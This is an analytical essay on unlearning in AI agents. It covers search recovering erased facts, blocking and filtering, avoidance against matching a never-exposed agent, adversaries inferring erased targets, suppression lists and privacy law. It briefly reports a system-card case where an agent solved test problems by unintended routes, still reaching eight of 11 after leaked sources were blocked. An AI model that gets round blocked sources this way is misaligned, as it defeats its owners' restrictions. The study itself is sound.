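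Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with NPO. Tools raised its score on erased facts from 28.3 to 86.0 in the study by Chen and colleagues, but lowered it from 21.9 to 10.7 in AUBench, the study by Lin and colleagues. The results probably differ mainly because only Chen and colleagues' agent could use its tools well. Tools also raised that agent's score on related facts it was supposed to keep, from 45.1 to 80.7. Chen and colleagues ran their models in software designed for Qwen agents, whereas Lin and colleagues had first trained theirs on plain questions and answers, which may have weakened their tool use.

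The sources differed too. The web has plenty of information about Stephen King, while AUBench's pages may have contained nothing about the erased authors.

The scoring could also widen the gap. For famous people, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the reference answer appeared in the response, regardless of length, whereas F1 penalises extra words. If the reference is "Portland, Maine" and the agent gives it within a 20-word answer, the answer scores 100% on the first measure but only 2 × 2 ÷ (20 + 2), or about 18%, on F1.

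AUBench is therefore good evidence that results for a model alone do not predict results for the whole agent, but it provides little evidence of how much erased information an agent with a working search tool would recover.

### Blocking sources, blocking queries or training the agent

An owner who controls the agent's tools can block the sources that contain the erased fact. The best evidence on blocking comes from studies of cheating, in which search agents find the answers to test questions online. An answer key is much like a forget target, because the researchers want the agent to work normally without finding it.

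Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that three search agents from Perplexity retrieved copies of the answers to about 3% of the questions in common benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, while overall performance fell only modestly. Turning search off lowered performance far more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, one agent scored about three times as high with search as without it.

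An agent blocked from one site may still find copies of the information on others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a follow-up on medical questions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked for leaked answers on exam-preparation sites, in forums and in question banks. The agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. Turning search off prevented this but lowered accuracy from 87% to 72%. On MedQA, another medical benchmark, accuracy fell by only about two points, so the loss depends on how much the task relies on looking things up.

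A test of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that blocking sources is easy, but its main weakness is that an agent can still find the information another way. According to Anthropic's system card, the company found that an agent system had solved 11 problems in a web-search test in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran the problems, and the system still solved eight. This is a good result for ordinary work, but if an owner wanted to keep the agent from finding a particular fact, it would mean that the agent had found it by another route in eight of 11 cases.

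A company could also block access for only some users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

Another option is to block queries about the target. The filter applies across all websites, but it can miss queries that describe the target differently. It could block "Stephen King birthplace" but allow a search for horror writers from Maine, which might return the same fact. If it blocked every search that mentioned King, the agent could no longer answer questions about the films based on his books.

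Shumailov and colleagues argue that filtering has fundamental limits because whether a query is permissible can depend on its context. They don't measure how many useful queries a filter would block, and neither AUBench nor the study by Chen and colleagues tests such a filter. Checking search results before the model reads them would catch facts that turn up unexpectedly, but it also requires control of the tools.

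Training is the only one of these options that a developer can use without controlling the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that online retrieval limits what training-time measures can guarantee on their own. Agentic tool unlearning only partly overcomes this limitation, and the results for Qwen3-4B show that a stronger effect comes with greater drawbacks.

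| Second-stage training | Hours of training | Recovery of erased facts | Score on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | 60.6 |
| Fixed refusals | 1.10 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Preferred and rejected attempts | 1.35 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| Agentic tool unlearning | 1.97 | 47.5 | 55.8 |

Training the model on pairs of preferred and rejected attempts reduced recovery about half as much as the full method did and left the model's knowledge of related facts almost unchanged. The full method lowered scores on related facts by about five points and could produce false answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the trained agent would still use an erased fact that a user deliberately supplied, such as a home address for a delivery.

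The benefit of this training depends partly on who the restriction is meant to stop. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with access to the same search tool could find the information directly. Training is more useful for preventing the agent from repeating a fact to someone who was not looking for it.

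## Whether avoiding something counts as forgetting it

Suppose an owner has deleted an agent's records of a place, and a rule, a filter or further training now keeps the agent away from it. Whether the agent has forgotten the place depends on the standard used. One standard counts the place as forgotten if the agent behaves like the reference agent, which never encountered the place, and another does so if the agent never encounters the place again.

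Researchers have judged similar behaviour in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues counted it as a failure to forget when an agent kept avoiding a provider after the user had revoked the preference behind the avoidance, because the reference agent often chose that provider. Ye and colleagues count it as a success when an agent keeps avoiding cabinet 6. However, the paper by Ye and colleagues uses both standards. Under its equations, the agent must never return to a forgotten state, but the agent must also act like one that never saw the information.

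### Where the standards conflict

In the three-by-three grid, the reference agent has never entered the centre but can see the whole grid. It goes straight through the centre because any other route takes twice as many moves. An agent with a rule against entering the centre always goes round, so it never meets the target again, but it behaves differently from the reference agent on every run. If the owner had erased the memory of the top-left corner instead, both agents would take the same route, and avoiding the target would not conflict with matching the reference agent.

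Many cases lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that the reference agent visits the target on a single run. An agent that obeys the rule perfectly never does. If an observer watches *n* independent runs and sees no visit, this result is

1 / (1 − *q*)^*n*

times as likely with the obedient agent as with the reference agent. In the provider test, the reference agent chose the formerly excluded provider 68% of the time. Five choices in a row that avoid it are therefore about 300 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.32^5) if the agent is avoiding it on purpose. If *q* is only 0.01, even 100 runs without a visit give a ratio of just 2.7, which is weak evidence.

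A rule against reacquiring the target is therefore easiest to notice when it is most needed. If *q* is high, an agent without the rule would soon reacquire the target, so an agent that follows it soon looks suspicious. Nobody is likely to notice the avoidance if *q* is low, but deletion alone might then have kept the target out of memory for a long time.

If a self-driving car never passes the home of a person who asked for erasure, anyone who plots its routes could find the gap. The gap shows where to look, although an observer would still have to consider other explanations, such as an obstacle or an out-of-date map.

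Lin and colleagues want an agent to unlearn the behaviour of seeking an erased fact, so a filter that only blocks the search would not satisfy them. Their demand is reasonable if the agent searches because of something left over from its past. But an agent that has never encountered a fact will often search for it when a user asks, so by the reference standard, searching can be a sign that forgetting worked. Comparing the agent with the reference agent in a test environment, with the filter switched off, would show whether the searching is left over from the agent's past.

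### The inference and reconstruction tests

Ye and colleagues recognise that avoidance can reveal what an agent has forgotten. They describe an adversary who can give the agent tasks and watch what it does. To find out whether the owner has erased a particular cell, the adversary sets tasks whose best solution passes through that cell. If the agent keeps choosing worse routes, the adversary can be fairly confident that the cell was erased, unless an agent that had never encountered the cell would avoid it too.

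They tested this in GridWorld. For a forgotten environment, the adversary instead tried to reconstruct the layout from the agent's movements. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini for three ways of giving the agent its rule.

| Measure | Form of the rule | Before forgetting | After forgetting | Never-exposed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs through the erased cell | Ordinary language | 99% | 2% | 1% |
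| | Python code | 98% | 5% | 1% |
| | Examples | 95% | 24% | 1% |
| Runs along the erased trajectory | Ordinary language | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | Python code | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| | Examples | 96% | 27% | 1% |
| Layout reconstructed | Ordinary language | 96% | 18% | 15% |
| | Python code | 97% | 28% | 16% |
| | Examples | 98% | 43% | 17% |

With rules in ordinary language, the agent came close to the never-exposed agent on every measure. The same was true with Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, where the two agents differed by at most one percentage point on cells and trajectories and four points on layouts. Ye and colleagues conclude that an adversary would find it hard to infer what the agent has forgotten.

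### How the comparison agent was built

The best routes ran through the cell, so an agent that had never been there should have crossed it on most runs. The never-exposed agent rarely crossed it, probably because the researchers had kept the cell out of all its instructions, even during the test.

The comparison agent was therefore probably one whose map left the cell out, rather than one that had simply never visited it. The unlearning prompts can hide a location in much the same way. One of them, for example, removes cabinet 6 from the agent's list of options. The close match between 2% and 1% shows that two ways of hiding a cell lead to similar avoidance, not that an adversary would mistake the agent for one that can see the cell but has never visited it.

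An adversary who can see the grid could exploit this by testing every cell in turn. The agent would presumably cross most cells whenever they were on the best route, but would cross the erased one on only 2% of runs. The adversary could not tell whether the agent had forgotten that cell or had never been told about it, but would still have found the cell that someone wanted to hide. The researchers did not test this attack. They measured how often the agent crossed a cell they had already chosen.

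The reconstruction result is more useful because it matters even without a comparison agent. An adversary watching the agent could recover 96% of the layout before forgetting and only 18% afterwards, a drop the delivery drone's owner would welcome. But a newcomer that could see the layout would probably move through it efficiently and reveal much more than 15% of it. The agent also takes nearly three times as many steps in the forgotten grid as before, so an adversary could tell which environment the owner erased even without recovering most of its layout.

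A fairer test would give the comparison agent the same description of the grid as the other agents, but no experience of the erased cell. The adversary would watch the agent and then guess which cell was erased. If the grid had 25 open cells, a random guess would be right 4% of the time, and the test would measure how far the adversary's accuracy exceeded that.

### Rules that name what was erased

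A rule has to identify what it forbids, so it can preserve the information the owner wanted to delete. The prompts that name cabinet 6 or list a room's furniture do this.

How much a rule preserves depends on the target. "Do not open cabinet 6" reveals which cabinet matters but not what is inside, while "Never repeat Alice's door code, 74200" preserves the whole secret. A rule can also make the target easier to find. Cabinet 6 may have been one of hundreds of entries in the agent's memory before the deletion, but it may now be the only item on a list of things that someone wanted forgotten. An agent may also disclose the list. When Yao and colleagues instructed agents to forget information, the agents usually revealed what they had been told to forget if asked.

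One solution is to keep the list in a separate program that checks the agent's actions and memory entries. The model never sees the list, so nobody can get it by asking the model. But if the agent tries to open cabinet 6 and receives an error, it may write in its memory that cabinet 6 is off limits. The program can avoid this by removing the cabinet from the agent's options before the model sees them. The list still exists on the owner's system, and someone watching the agent can still see what it avoids.

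The program could store a hash of each target instead of its name. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the original but hard to reverse directly. This gives little protection if there are few possible targets, because an attacker can hash every possibility and look for a match. A kitchen with six cabinets takes at most six guesses, and a five-digit door code takes at most 100,000. A computer that tries a billion possibilities a second can go through every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this unless the attacker also obtains the key, which the program needs whenever it checks a new entry.

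A broader rule can avoid naming the target, as Ye and colleagues' trajectory prompt partly does. For example, an owner could forbid a robot from recording the contents of any cabinet.

CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives similar advice for AI systems that might output personal data. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) recommends general rules against generating personal data rather than a "blacklist" of people who have exercised their rights. It accepts a blacklist as a fallback, but says the organisation should keep the list secure and check whether the filter changes the system's outputs in a way that could identify the people on it. An agent that conspicuously avoids a subject can reveal what it is avoiding in the same way.

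A broad rule can also remove the conflict between the standards if it applies from the beginning. Suppose no household robot of a certain model ever opens a medicine cabinet. The reference agent follows this rule too, so a robot that has forgotten the cabinet can behave like the reference agent and still never go back. But none of these robots can fetch medicine. And if an owner introduces a broad rule the day after a request, the rule reveals roughly what the request was about.

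### Choosing a standard by purpose

Computer scientists have faced a similar choice in defining deletion for online services. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) compares two definitions.

The stricter one, deletion-as-confidentiality, requires that other people cannot tell whether Alice asked a service to delete her data or never used the service. Private file storage can meet this requirement, but a public bulletin board cannot, because other people can read Alice's posts before she deletes them.

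Cohen and colleagues propose deletion-as-control instead. The service may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, its behaviour and internal state must not depend on her data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. The definition imagines replaying everyone else's messages to the service without Alice's, and requires the service's real state after deletion to be one that this replay could plausibly produce. If Bob copied one of Alice's posts, his copy stays on the board because it is among the replayed messages. Selective replay similarly keeps later messages as people actually sent them.

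Deletion-as-control therefore does not require a service to remove information that someone else has supplied again. But if both definitions are read literally, a service seems to violate them by keeping a list of people whose data it must not collect. A service that had never dealt with Alice would have no entry for her on that list, so the entry is a trace of her.

For agents, the best standard depends on why the owner wants something forgotten.

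| Reason for the request | Suitable standard | Problem with choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| The information is outdated | Behave like the reference agent | An agent that avoids a cupboard never learns what is in it now |
| The behaviour is dangerous | Never do it again | The reference agent might do it too |
| A stored record could leak | Keep no new record | Banning visits may block useful tasks |
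| An observer could infer what was erased | Behave like the reference agent | Avoidance points to the target |

When the goal is safety, naming the target is often harmless. A drone's operator has no reason to hide that an area is restricted airspace, but may still want to hide what the drone learned there.

Privacy is harder because one request can involve both a leak and an observer. The homeowner who asks a self-driving car to forget an address presumably doesn't want the car to keep a record of the house or an observer to notice a suspicious gap in its routes. The car could meet both wishes by driving past as usual while a filter keeps the address out of its memory. This would break the condition against revisiting a forgotten state, but it seems closer to what the homeowner wants than a permanent detour.

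### Erasure and suppression in data protection law

Regulators have dealt with the return of deleted data for years, though mostly in customer databases. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, which include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person withdraws consent and there is no other lawful basis. Article 17 does not require the organisation to behave as though it had never held the data, nor does it explain how to stop the same data from coming back.

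The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, addresses the problem of reacquiring deleted data in its guidance on direct marketing. In its example, a person asks a company to stop calling, and the company simply deletes their phone number. A few months later, the company buys a list that includes the number and calls again, which breaks the law.

The ICO therefore advises companies to put the person's details on a suppression list instead of only deleting them. The company checks any new marketing list against it. The ICO's *Right to object* describes suppression as keeping just enough information to respect the person's preference. Someone who asks for complete erasure still has no automatic right to be removed from the list, because the company keeps it to honour the objection, not for marketing.

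A person can change their mind, and their most recent wishes count, but the company cannot contact them just to ask whether they have. An agent that kept asking a user whether it should still forget an address would be a similar nuisance.

For AI models, CNIL distinguishes erasing data from suppressing its effects. It considers retraining the most effective response to an erasure request because retraining can remove the data from the model. If retraining would be disproportionate, or the next round is some time away, CNIL recommends filtering the outputs, provided the filter is effective and hard to get around. A company can therefore sometimes answer an erasure request through avoidance, although CNIL acknowledges that the filter leaves the data in the model.

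### California's repeated deletion

California's Delete Act goes further because it is based on the assumption that deleted data will return. It covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. A person can tell every broker to delete their data with a single request, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, reports that more than 300,000 Californians had signed up by August 1, 2026, when brokers had to start processing the requests.

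The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a broker to delete the person's information again at least once every 45 days after the first deletion. The broker also may not sell or share new information about that person, with some exceptions. These provisions do not ban the broker from collecting the information again.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* sets out the detailed rules. Brokers receive a list of hashed identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, along with the hashing algorithm. Before comparing the list with their own records, they must put the records in a standard form, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez". This prevents many missed matches caused by differences in capitals or spacing. A broker could still work out the phone numbers on the list by hashing every possible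 number, so the protection depends partly on a legal ban on using the list for anything else.

When a broker finds a match, it must also delete inferences it has drawn from the data. These inferences resemble the summaries and notes that an agent derives from its records. But the broker must keep the minimum information needed to recognise the person in future, and the regulation's definition of "delete" makes an exception for this.

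A broker must keep people on the list even if it has no data on them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Processing DROP requests* gives the example of a broker that reports "not found" for a person and collects information about them several months later. The broker must then delete the information and change the status to "deleted". Brokers that miss the 45-day deadline may have to pay $200 per consumer per day.

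### Applying these practices to agents

The UK and Californian rules support keeping a small record of what an agent should forget, as long as the record holds only what is necessary and serves no other purpose. An agent's owner could follow the same limits by storing the record outside the model and using it only to check actions or new memory entries.

California's approach also suggests an alternative to avoidance. The agent could go wherever its tasks lead, while a program searches its memory every night and deletes any new record of the target. Because the agent's routes would not change, an observer could not learn from them what the owner had erased. But records would exist for part of the day. If the agent has a 5% chance of recording the target on each run and makes ten runs a day, the program would find a new record on about 40% of nights. It would also have to find any summaries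 or notes the agent had since made from the record.

These practices are harder to apply to routes, which have no standard form for a program to match. The rules also concern data that organisations hold, use and sell, so they offer little guidance on whether a robot may walk past a cupboard. Apart from CNIL's warning about blacklists, they do not address whether an outsider could infer from a system's behaviour what it had deleted. The ICO's case for suppression depends on a person's objection, which the company must keep honouring. An owner who is only clearing out old notes has much less reason to keep a trace of them.

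It may also be unclear who has to act on a request. CNIL points out that a person may think a model contains their data when the answer came from a web search or a connected database. If a third party added the database, the person has to send the request to that party. An agent might use a model from one company, a memory service from another and a search tool from a third. Someone who wants it to forget an address might have to contact all three, and the agent could still find the address again on a website that none of them controls.
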